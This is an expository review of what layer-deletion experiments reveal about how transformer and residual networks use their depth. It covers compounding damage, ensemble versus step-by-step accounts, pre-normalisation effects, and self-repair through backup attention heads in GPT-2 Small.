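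Larger Llama 2 models responded similarly when they lost the same share of layers. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on ARC helped when fewer than 30% of the layers were missing and hurt when more were.

### Why the costs compound

Garcia measured how much perplexity rises when several layers are removed from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and had a perplexity of 19.19 on his test text with all its layers in place. The last two columns compare the measured increase with two predictions calculated from the single-layer increases, one by adding the percentages and the other by multiplying the perplexity ratios.

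| Layers removed | Perplexity | Increase | If percentages added | If ratios multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.17 | 5.1% | | |
| 15 | 20.23 | 5.4% | | |
| 13 | 20.43 | 6.5% | | |
| 5 and 15 | 21.45 | 11.8% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 23.46 | 22.3% | 17.0% | 18.0% |

Garcia gives 16.5% as the perplexity increase expected from removing three layers if their effects add, but his single-layer figures sum to 17.0%. Multiplying the effects is the fairer baseline, because increases that add in the loss multiply in perplexity. Doing so accounts for only one of the 5.3 percentage points by which the three-layer increase exceeds the sum. Removing layer 13 raises perplexity by 6.5% in the intact model but by 9.4% once layers 5 and 15 are missing.

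The damage measured when layers are deleted one at a time already includes the effect of giving every later layer an unfamiliar input, which is the usual explanation, and any amplification of the error by those layers. Neither effect is enough to explain why deleting several layers together does more damage than the separate deletions combined.

One possibility is that one layer had been opposing the other. In the earlier first-order estimate, two neighbouring layers add g₁ + g₂ + J₂g₁ to their input. The amounts removed are:

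- layer 1 deleted: g₁ + J₂g₁
- layer 2 deleted: g₂ + J₂g₁
- both deleted: g₁ + g₂ + J₂g₁

Adding the effects of the two separate deletions counts the interaction J₂g₁ twice, while the effect of the joint deletion includes it once. Let g₁ and g₂ both be 1 and J₂g₁ be −0.4, so the second layer partly cancels the first. Deleting either layer alone removes 0.6, but deleting both removes 1.6, more than the sum of 1.2. If the interaction were +0.4, the joint deletion would remove 2.4, less than the sum of 2.8.

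Deleting several layers together can also produce a larger KL divergence than the sum of the single deletions even when the layers don't interact. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so two equal changes in the same direction together produce about four times the divergence of one. Comparing the logit changes from each single deletion with those from the joint deletion could show which explanation applies to GPT-2 Medium. If the logit changes add up but the divergences do not, the cause is this quadratic growth.

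The damage from removing layers can compound much more strongly than in the table. SLEB, a pruning method from 2024, ranks layers by how their removal affects the output. Its one-pass form ranked layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium as the two least important. Removing layer 3 alone degraded performance by 5.3%, but removing both degraded it by 63.2%. When SLEB remeasured the remaining layers after each removal, it chose layer 14 second, and removing the pair degraded performance by 11.7%. A layer that looks redundant may be dispensable only while another particular layer is present.

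### Replacement distance and interchange distance

Some researchers look for redundant layers by comparing pairs. Garcia defines two such measures, both based on KL divergence from the intact model, averaged over a set of prompts:

- Replacement distance: replace layer i with layer j, then, in a separate test, j with i, and take the larger of the two average divergences.
- Interchange distance: swap layers i and j and take the average divergence.

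A small replacement distance means that either layer can substitute for the other. Layers that compute quite different functions can still have a small interchange distance, which means that their order matters little.

On Qwen3-8B, the two measures disagree strongly. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26 had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334.

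Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Garcia takes the larger of the replacement values for the two directions and calls this conservative, but it makes replacement look worse and so widens the gap. For neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, using the mean instead lowers the average replacement distance from 1.13 to 0.75 and barely changes the ranking of pairs.

Garcia then used each measure to choose which layers to remove. The figures are increases in perplexity on the same 5,000 words of text, without fine-tuning.

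| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random set | SLEB, measured again after each removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 28.3% |

On Qwen3-8B, the interchange test selected layers near the middle and the replacement test selected layers near the end. Removing the later layers did much more damage. The 10.2% figure comes from the better of two methods for choosing three layers from the interchange distances. The other method gave 15.3%, still far below replacement's 48.1%.

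On Llama-3.1-8B, interchange selected layers 24, 25 and 26, while replacement selected 9, 10 and 11, and removing either set did equal damage. Removing a random set did the same damage, so the tie does not show that both measures had found especially redundant layers. SLEB did less damage by removing layers 10, 11 and 25, which come from both sets. Removing adjacent layers together can do a lot of damage even when removing each one alone appears to do little, as with layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium.

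Garcia recommends interchange for choosing layers when replacement distances are high, but not all of his data support this. Across neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement distance correlated at 0.78 with the damage from removing whichever layer of the pair did less damage when removed, compared with 0.62 for interchange distance. Replacement distance predicted damage better overall, but the first layers chosen using it were poor ones to remove.

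These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its figures conflict. For example, one table lists the degradation from removing five layers of Qwen3-8B chosen by Block Influence as 259.8%, and another lists it as 137.7%. The direction of the main contrast is more reliable than its exact size.

### How the gap grows in training

The gap between the two distances is small before training and grows during it. Garcia measured it for neighbouring layers at several points in the training of two 24-layer Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, replacement distance exceeded interchange distance by 0.035 on average at the start and by 0.263 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B, the difference grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily.

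Both models had the same residual connections throughout training, so the architecture alone does not produce a large gap. Garcia suggests that layers specialise during training, which makes them harder to replace, while neighbouring layers remain easy to reorder. However, an untrained model's predictions probably depend little on its layers, so both distances would start small, and the gap could grow just because the layers start to affect the predictions. The ratio of the two distances at each point in training would be a better test of specialisation.

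The average also hides large differences between pairs. The final average gap was larger in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-410M, but the median gap was smaller (0.067 compared with 0.148). A few pairs with very large gaps raised the average in the larger model.

### Sudden failures and uneven redundancy

Some networks tolerate several removals and then fail at the next one. In *Six Layers Less*, Aagaard and Detlefsen (2026) removed layers from the 32-layer encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They first removed each layer alone and ranked the layers by the increase in word error rate, averaged over four languages. Removing the six lowest-ranked layers raised the error rate from 18.2% to 21.9%. Training the shortened encoder to reproduce the original's output lowered the error rate to 20.1%.

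Removing a seventh layer raised the error sharply. Aagaard and Detlefsen tried ten candidates for that layer, and even the best made the total increase in error 2.6 times as large as with six layers removed. Path counting does not predict such a jump.

Removing a different set of seven layers might do less damage, so seven is not necessarily the encoder's limit. Every candidate for the seventh removal was tested with the same six layers already missing. The choice of layers mattered when six were removed, since fifty random sets of six from layers 1 to 15 raised the error rate by between 5 and 471 percentage points. Aagaard and Detlefsen also chose the layers using the same test data on which they reported the result, so the reported loss after six removals may be too small.

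The location of redundant layers can also differ between types of model. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied VGGT and two related models, which reconstruct camera positions and 3D scenes from several images. They tried removing each possible run of consecutive layers from the part that combines the images, which has 36 or 48 layers. All three models had a broad redundant region early on and a narrower one near the end, while cuts through the middle did more damage. In language models, the redundant layers usually lie in the middle or later. One reason for the difference may be that a pre-trained image encoder processes the input before it reaches these layers.

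The VGGT results also show that the damage from removing layers doesn't always compound. When Zhang and colleagues removed one run of layers from each redundant region, the total damage was close to the sum of the damage from removing each run alone. The second cut did nearly the same damage whether or not the first had been made, with correlations of at least 0.97 across possible second cuts. However, the remaining layers separated these runs, and the damage was measured as errors in geometry rather than loss on text. Damage may therefore compound mainly between layers that depend on each other.

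The most dramatic collapse is poor evidence because the deleted layers had not been chosen by a deletion test. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) set the weights of nine "redundant" layers in SmolLM2-135M to zero, which amounts to deleting them, and perplexity rose from 22.6 to over 15 million. He had called a layer redundant if perplexity changed little when he replaced its weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights.

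Averaging layers' weights and deleting a layer can give very different results as tests of redundancy. Garcia found that merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%.

The nine layers also include the first and the last, which do not have two neighbours to average. Wietrzykowski lists both with a change of exactly 0.0%, probably because the test left them untouched. When he added noise to the last layer's weights, perplexity rose to 1,289, so that layer was not redundant. Deleting the first layer alone ruined every language model in the single-layer experiments, so its removal could explain the collapse without any compounding. The evaluation text was only ten sentences. The paper also reports another zeroing result of 969,198 under an unclear label. Repeating the test without the first and last layers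 would show whether the other seven can be removed together.

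## Averaging, small updates or step-by-step composition

Deleting a layer can be harmless for different reasons, depending on how a network uses its depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might use its depth in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026).

With composition, each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, as when one layer joins the tokens of a name and a later one retrieves a fact about its bearer. With smooth steps, the layers move the state along a smooth curve a little at a time, much as a computer solves a differential equation numerically. With ensemble averaging, similar layers each make a rough attempt at the same overall change, and their separate errors partly cancel in the sum. The accounts make different predictions:

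| | Composition | Smooth steps | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one layer | Breaks later layers that need its output | Skips one small step | Removes one of many similar contributions |
| Change per layer in deeper models | No general decrease | Shrinks as 1/depth | Shrinks as 1/depth |
| Directions of neighbouring updates | Can be unrelated | Similar | Partly shared, blurred by separate errors |
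| Loss due to limited depth | Depends on the data | Proportional to 1/depth³ after full training | Proportional to 1/depth |

### Iterative estimation

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offered an early alternative to the ensemble interpretation that falls between smooth steps and averaging. To explain how a block could keep working when deletions changed its input, they proposed that all blocks between two downsampling steps estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate and the others refine it. On this view, deleting a block makes the next block's input less accurate but does not change what that input represents, and blocks in the same group can be swapped to some extent.

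If aₖ is the estimate of a feature after block k and A is its final value, the proposal requires the average of aₖ − A over the data to be zero. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in three of the four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last group, the estimates were on average below the final values.

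The shrinking spread is weak evidence. If A is the value at the end of the group, even a sum of unrelated additions gets closer to A with every block, because fewer additions remain.

### Angles between successive states

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of each account in language models. They ran two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, while most middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles.

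They then compared each token's 24 angles with two idealised patterns. In the first, every middle layer turns the stream by 0.45 radians, or about 26°. In the second, the turning stops after the first few layers. The tokens formed two clusters, with 99.6% of them in the cluster near the first pattern. Most of the rest were the first tokens of documents. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 models and less clear for OPT models.

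Composition might suggest that easy tokens need fewer layers, but then many more tokens should have stopped changing early. The result rules out only this simple version of composition, because the angle measures how far a layer turned the state, not what it computed. Layers computing quite different things could each turn the state by 26°.

Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/depth. This is better evidence that the updates have something in common. If unrelated updates together moved the state the same distance in every model, they would shrink only as 1/√depth, because n unrelated steps cover a distance proportional to √n. The comparison is imperfect because the deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too.

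Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which counts against smooth steps. It does not show that the layers are similar, because two unrelated vectors with a thousand coordinates are also nearly perpendicular. Suppose each update consists of a shared part of length a and a separate error of length b, all at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between two updates is then

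a² / (a² + b²)

At an angle of 80°, for example, b is about 2.2 times a. If such layers all approximate the same change, each approximation is mostly error.

Garcia found that neighbouring layers of Qwen3-8B were poor substitutes for each other, and Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that repeating one middle layer did more harm than skipping the whole group. These results rule out interchangeable copies, but not an average over very noisy attempts. In this simple model, the squared length of the change in the sum is a² + b² when a layer is deleted and 2b² when its output is replaced with another layer's, so replacement is worse whenever b is larger than a.

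### Deriving the two scaling laws

Suppose a network has n layers and layer i adds (t + eᵢ)/n, where t is the total change required and eᵢ is that layer's error. The final state then misses its target by

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

If the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have an average squared length of σ², the squared miss averages nσ²/n², or σ²/n. The loss is lowest when the state is on target, so its slope there is zero and a small miss raises the loss in proportion to the square of the miss. The extra loss is therefore proportional to 1/n, so doubling the depth halves it.

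The argument fails if the layers make the same mistakes. When every pair of errors has correlation c, the squared miss averages

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/n)

which never falls below cσ², however many layers the network has.

Suppose n layers follow a smooth curve, each covering 1/n of it. During a step, the correct direction changes by an amount proportional to 1/n, but the layer moves in one fixed direction, so it ends up off the curve by an amount proportional to 1/n². If these errors are independent, n of them add up to √n times one error, which is proportional to 1/n^1.5. The extra loss is proportional to the square of this total error, or 1/n³, so doubling the depth divides it by eight.

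Independence is a surprising assumption for a smooth curve, because neighbouring steps usually err in the same direction. If they do, the errors add up to n × 1/n² = 1/n, and the extra loss is proportional to 1/n². For example, the solution of y′ = y grows from 1 to 2.718 in one unit of time. The simplest numerical method reaches 2.594 in ten steps and 2.653 in twenty, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

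A trained layer can do better because it can learn to correct a predictable error. In this example, multiplying by e^(1/n) instead of 1 + 1/n at each step gives the exact answer. The errors that remain after training may then be closer to independent. Liu and colleagues treat 1/n² as the worst case and 1/n³ as the typical one.

### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on small residual networks made of MLPs, without attention. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce the output probabilities of a fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so its state moved smoothly. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the state moved like a random walk, which a shallower student cannot follow step by step.

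They fitted the extra loss as a constant divided by a power of the student's depth. The exponent was always close to 1 for random-walk teachers, while for smooth teachers it was close to 1 early in training and approached 3 once training converged. They also tried a student design that first estimates the midpoint of each step, a standard way to follow a smooth curve more accurately. This raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers but left it at about 1 for random-walk teachers.

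Student networks trained on random-walk teachers also resembled language models internally. Each layer rotated the hidden state by a similar, small angle, and the updates from neighbouring layers were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models probably rely on ensemble averaging in most of their layers.

But an exponent of 1 does not rule out smooth steps. When a smooth teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, its students learned so slowly that their exponent was still near 1 at the end of the experiment. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they wanted to explain depth scaling after convergence. However, the next token in text is often highly predictable, and developers usually stop training language models while the loss is still falling, so the slow-learning case may be the relevant one.

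The main remaining evidence against smooth steps is the weak correlation between neighbouring updates, but it isn't decisive either. Neighbouring updates were more alike in students of smooth teachers than in students of random-walk teachers, but the angles between them were still far from zero.

### The fitted depth exponent

To measure depth scaling in real language models, Liu and colleagues fitted 203 results from the Chinchilla experiments of 2022 with the formula

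L = A/m^α + B/n^β + C/D^γ + L₀

where m is the model's width, n its depth, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.4% on average. Leaving the first and last layers out of the depth count gave 1.1 ± 0.2, as one might expect if only the middle layers average.

If the formula is right, an exponent of 3 is six standard errors from the fitted value. But the effects of depth and width are hard to separate in this fit because the deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, with depth roughly proportional to width^0.67. Along that trend, a depth term with exponent 1.2 behaves like a width term with exponent 0.8, which is not far from the fitted width exponent of 0.98. The two terms can be distinguished only using models that depart from the trend.

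The size of the uncertainty in the depth exponent is also unclear, because refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the data gave 1.01 ± 0.02, a spread 15 times narrower than in the main fit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed the formula rather than deriving it, and that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling and pattern of angles.

### Functional groups of layers

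They are also consistent with a weaker form of composition. Layers might form functional groups, where each group builds on the one before and the layers within a group average out their errors. A deeper model would have larger groups rather than more of them. The scaling law would then describe what an extra layer contributes, which can be very little even if the model as a whole depends on composition.

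To illustrate this, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They disrupted the prediction by adding noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name. They then restored the residual stream to its value from the undisturbed run, one layer and one token at a time. Restoring any token of the name helped recover the answer in earlier layers, while restoring "downtown" helped in later layers.

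This is better evidence for two stages than for averaging within each stage. Liu and colleagues argue that many layers in a group hold noisy versions of the same information, because restoring the state after any of them helps. But restoring the residual stream brings back everything added by the embedding and all layers up to that point. If restoration works at ten neighbouring layers, that therefore does not show that each of the ten supplies the fact. The evidence also comes from one prompt, and from only one model because five smaller Pythia models hardly ever predicted "Seattle" even without the noise.

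### How much later layers react

Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the dependence between layers more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed:

|Δ − Δ′| / |Δ|

Here Δ is what the later layer adds in the intact model, and Δ′ is what it adds after the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and problems because an average could hide a rare but strong reaction.

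Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the contributions of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers were still about as important for the prediction as the early ones. In another test, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction for the current token without producing much that other layers use.

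Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. If it had the same early layers plus new ones on top, layers with the same number should have matched best. Groups of layers with a shared function would also match by relative depth if the groups were larger in deeper models.

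### Effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the boundary between the two halves in models of different sizes. They defined effective depth as the point where the average cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, which means that layers change from mostly opposing what is already in the stream to mostly reinforcing it. Gahtan and colleagues use "effective depth" for a different measure.

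The table shows effective depth as a share of all layers in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models. AIME's competition mathematics problems are harder than GSM8K's school problems.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The share hardly depends on model size, and in all four models it was lower on the competition problems than on the school ones. Training on long written reasoning did not consistently increase it. On GSM8K, it was 0.73 in the base 32B model and 0.67 in a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues infer that models trained this way reason better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply at each token.

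The boundary depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues also measure the layer at which the logit lens prediction has come halfway to the final one, which puts the boundary for the 7B model on GSM8K at 0.93 instead of 0.75. For one 1.5B model, the same measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. They acknowledge that the measures can be unstable. The term "effective depth" can also mislead, because layers beyond it still matter for the prediction.

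### Independence and averaging

Layers in the second half of the network react little when another layer is skipped, which only partly supports the ensemble interpretation. Averaging also requires the layers' errors to be uncorrelated, and the skipping experiment does not show this. Layers that barely affect each other can still make the same error, just as ten thermometers from a faulty batch can all read two degrees too high, so that their average is also two degrees too high.

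Layers that don't use each other's outputs can also have different functions. One might raise the logits of place names while another lowers those of words already used. Deleting either layer would then remove an effect that no other layer supplies, even if the average loss rose only a little.

Deleting several late layers and scaling up the outputs of the others could distinguish averaging from this division of labour. If the layers average, the scaling should restore the shared part of their contribution and much of the lost performance, but it should not if they do different jobs.

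The weak reactions may also occur because the late contributions are small. Removing a vector 5% as long as the residual stream changes the next layer's input only slightly, so even a layer that depends heavily on its input may hardly respond. A fairer comparison would disturb the stream by the same percentage at every depth.

### Pre-normalisation and near-identity layers

Most current language models use pre-normalisation, in which each attention or MLP step reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. This makes the outputs of late steps small relative to the stream, because the stream grows as outputs accumulate while each output stays roughly the same size. If each step added an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream would have length 2 after 4 steps, and the next output would be 50% as long as the stream. After 64 steps the stream would have length 8, and the next output would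 be 12.5% as long.

Pre-normalisation also makes late layers less sensitive to their input. The derivative of one step is

I + (∂f/∂z)(∂z/∂x)

where x is the stream, z is its normalised copy, f is the attention or MLP function and I is the identity matrix. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation σ of the stream, so ∂z/∂x shrinks as 1/σ and the derivative approaches I. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, use this to explain why deep layers contribute less than early ones.

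A derivative close to the identity means that a layer's contribution depends little on its input, which fits the weak reactions in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Deleting such a layer could still change the prediction, even if the layer always added the same vector and its derivative was therefore exactly the identity.

It is less clear how close real layers come to the identity. Sun and colleagues prove that σ² grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth, and their argument that deep layers approach the identity relies on the exponential case. But their growth formula multiplies σ² by 1 + 1/σ at each layer. If the formula is treated as an equality, σ² grows roughly as the square of depth, which is too slow for that argument.

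Their heatmaps of derivatives in LLaMA-2-7B show the off-diagonal entries fading with depth, but the heatmaps average over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others can cancel. Small entries can also add up. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 random entries with a typical size of 0.01 can stretch a vector by a factor of about 1.3. A derivative can therefore look like the identity on a heatmap even if the layer responds strongly in some directions, as Garcia's Jacobian norms suggest.

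The better evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they applied normalisation. With pre-normalisation, removing almost any single layer after the first had a negligible effect on a science exam benchmark. With post-normalisation, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, the early layers were dispensable but the deep ones were critical. BERT-Large, an older model with post-normalisation, showed the same pattern.

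Dilution can explain why the pattern reverses between the two designs. Residual connections and the number of paths cannot, because both designs share them. With post-normalisation, adding an output as long as the stream makes the sum √2 times longer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it by that factor. Early contributions therefore fade, and after twelve such steps the first is 1/64 of its original size. With pre-normalisation, late contributions are small from the start.

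### Changing how a model uses its depth

Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. It multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to slow the growth of the residual stream. They reported lower loss and more useful deep layers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found the opposite effect on depth use, because intermediate predictions reached their best accuracy at an even earlier layer with LayerNorm Scaling than in the ordinary models.

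A different training procedure did change how the models used their depth. Kapl and colleagues started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of four middle layers until the model reached its full depth. On a task that required tracking variables, accuracy in the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model levelled off by layer 18, while in the grown models it kept rising until the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more.

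With the better of two methods for choosing which layers to copy, the model had the same loss on new text as one trained in the ordinary way (1.96) but scored higher on mathematical word problems (18.6% against 13.8%). The architecture therefore does not determine how a model uses its depth, and models that use it differently can have the same average loss. This is also a reason to be cautious about inferring what layers do from a scaling law for average loss.

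The grown models tolerated swaps of whole groups of layers better than the ordinary model did, even though they relied more on their late layers. So a model can tolerate reordering without having unnecessary layers.

### Interactions between blocks

Small image networks allow a more complete test of how blocks depend on each other. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, ran ResNet-18, which has 8 residual blocks, with all 256 possible combinations of blocks switched on. They did the same for the 65,536 combinations of 16 blocks in ResNet-34. For each set of blocks, they then calculated an interaction, which is what the set contributes beyond the contributions of all smaller sets within it. For two blocks this is

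v(both) − v(only 1) − v(only 2) + v(neither)

where v is the output. In the earlier example with y₀ = 0.6, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = max(x − 1, 0), the interaction is 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2. This is exactly the amount that no path produced when run separately. Together with the output when all blocks are off, the contributions of single blocks and the interactions always add up to the full network's output.

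Neither network was a simple average of its sub-networks. The average output of all the sub-networks had the same top class as the full network on only 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34. Halving every block's output in ResNet-18 changed about 95% of its predictions. If each block simply added to the scores for each class, halving every block's output should usually have left the top class the same. Some of the changes may come from batch normalisation, whose stored constants no longer fit the smaller signals.

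The interactions also seemed to involve many blocks at once. Their total squared size was largest for sets of 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, sets of up to 3 blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total across all set sizes. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that short paths do not imply simple interactions.

But the calculation is biased towards large sets. An interaction among k blocks is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs, so if those outputs were unrelated random numbers, its average squared size would be proportional to 2ᵏ. Weighted by squared size, the average set would contain two thirds of the blocks, or 5.3 in ResNet-18 and 10.7 in ResNet-34. The measured averages were 5.0 and 9.9. The peaks may therefore arise mainly because the output changes erratically as blocks are switched off, rather than because blocks work together in groups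 of five or ten.

A minority of interactions accounted for most of the total squared size, but the small ones still affected predictions. In ResNet-18, the largest 128 of the 255 terms made up 99.7% of the total squared size but reproduced only 88% of the network's predictions. The largest interactions also varied somewhat with the class of the image, although most images shared a core set. Yan and colleagues call this soft routing, because every block runs for every image but different combinations of blocks contribute most to the result.

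These networks have few blocks, and each one changes the signal a lot, so the findings may not apply to the 54-block network of 2016 or to language models. Testing every combination of blocks in a 54-block network would take 2⁵⁴ runs per image. Deleting only two or three blocks at a time and measuring how their effects interact would be feasible and would keep the network closer to its normal operation.

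## Self-repair and how it differs from robustness

A network can keep working after it loses a component either because the remaining components are sufficient with their outputs unchanged, or because their outputs change in a way that compensates for the loss. Only the second is self-repair, and measuring error rates or perplexity does not show which occurred.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

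Separating self-repair from robustness requires two measurements of the same ablation, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines in terms of causal inference. The total effect is the change in a logit when everything downstream runs again on the altered residual stream. The change in direct effect is the change in that logit when all other components keep their outputs from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's contribution differs.

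*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* defines self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and its replacement adds roughly nothing. Its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the difference, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

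The meaning of a negative self-repair value depends on the sign of the head's direct effect. A head can lower the logit of the correct token. If its direct effect is −0.5 and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the rest of the model has offset most of the change. For a head with a positive direct effect, a negative value means that ablation lowers the logit by more than the head's direct contribution. If removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.8, later components depended on the head's output and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can happen together, and the formula gives only their net result. If some later heads add 0.4 to the logit and others reduce it by 0.3, self-repair is 0.1.

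The formula is also most informative for components near the end of the network. An early head may have almost no direct effect yet matter a great deal because later layers use its output. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that self-repair in this sense does not cover the replacement of such intermediate results.

A positive self-repair value also doesn't show that anything useful was preserved. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of two components, the first of which adds 3 to a logit. In one version, the second component always adds the negative of whatever the first adds, so the total is 0 with or without the first. In the other version, the second adds nothing while the first is working and 3 when it is missing, so the total is always 3. In both versions, removing the first component removes a direct effect of 3 but leaves the logit unchanged, so self-repair is 3, even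 though the first version had no net contribution to preserve. Cancellation also occurs in intact language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

### Robust without repair, fragile with it

Consider ten independent components that each add 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, for a total of 5, while the closest rival has a logit of 3. Removing one component lowers the correct token's logit to 4.5. The system is robust, since the correct token stays ahead after three removals and the rival only ties it after a fourth. But self-repair after the first removal is −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0, because no other component has changed its output.

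Now suppose one component supplies 4 of the 5 and all the others together supply 1. Removing the large component makes the others increase their combined contribution to 2.5. This is substantial self-repair, but the rival now scores higher.

| | Ten equal components | One dominant component |
|---|---|---|
| Logit before removal | 5 | 5 |
| Direct effect of the removed component | 0.5 | 4 |
| Logit after removal | 4.5 | 2.5 |
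| Self-repair | 0 | 1.5 |
| Still ahead of a rival at 3 | yes | no |

So neither robustness nor self-repair guarantees the other. The ensemble interpretation predicts something like the left-hand column, since the members of an ordinary ensemble do not respond when one of them is removed. Evidence of self-repair therefore does not add support for that interpretation. If anything, it shows that the components are less independent than the comparison with an ensemble suggests.

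The deletion experiments on image networks, and most of those on language models, measured only the total damage. A network with no self-repair could also show only a small rise in error or perplexity. Csordás and colleagues did measure how much later layers' contributions changed when an earlier layer was skipped, but not whether those changes offset the loss.

A more direct test is to remove a component and freeze the others at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing makes no difference in the system of ten equal components, but in the other system the logit falls to 1 with freezing and only to 2.5 without it. The response of the other components had therefore made up 1.5 of the loss.

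### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first came across self-repair in language models while studying how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers scored the model by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from that of the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

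Three heads in the later layers, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, carry out much of the final step. At the end of the sentence they attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction, while earlier heads steer their attention away from "John". To check that they had found all such heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the three together. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is correct.

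The ablation reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which on its own shows only robustness. Wang and colleagues found evidence of self-repair when they measured the direct effects again in the ablated model and saw that other heads were now promoting the correct name. They called the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers, so the number eight reflects their choice of cut-off.

In the intact model, only four of these eight heads behaved much like the original name movers. Two others attended to both names equally and copied both, and the remaining two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Rushing and Nanda later pointed out that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do in this task, and they need not be inactive otherwise.

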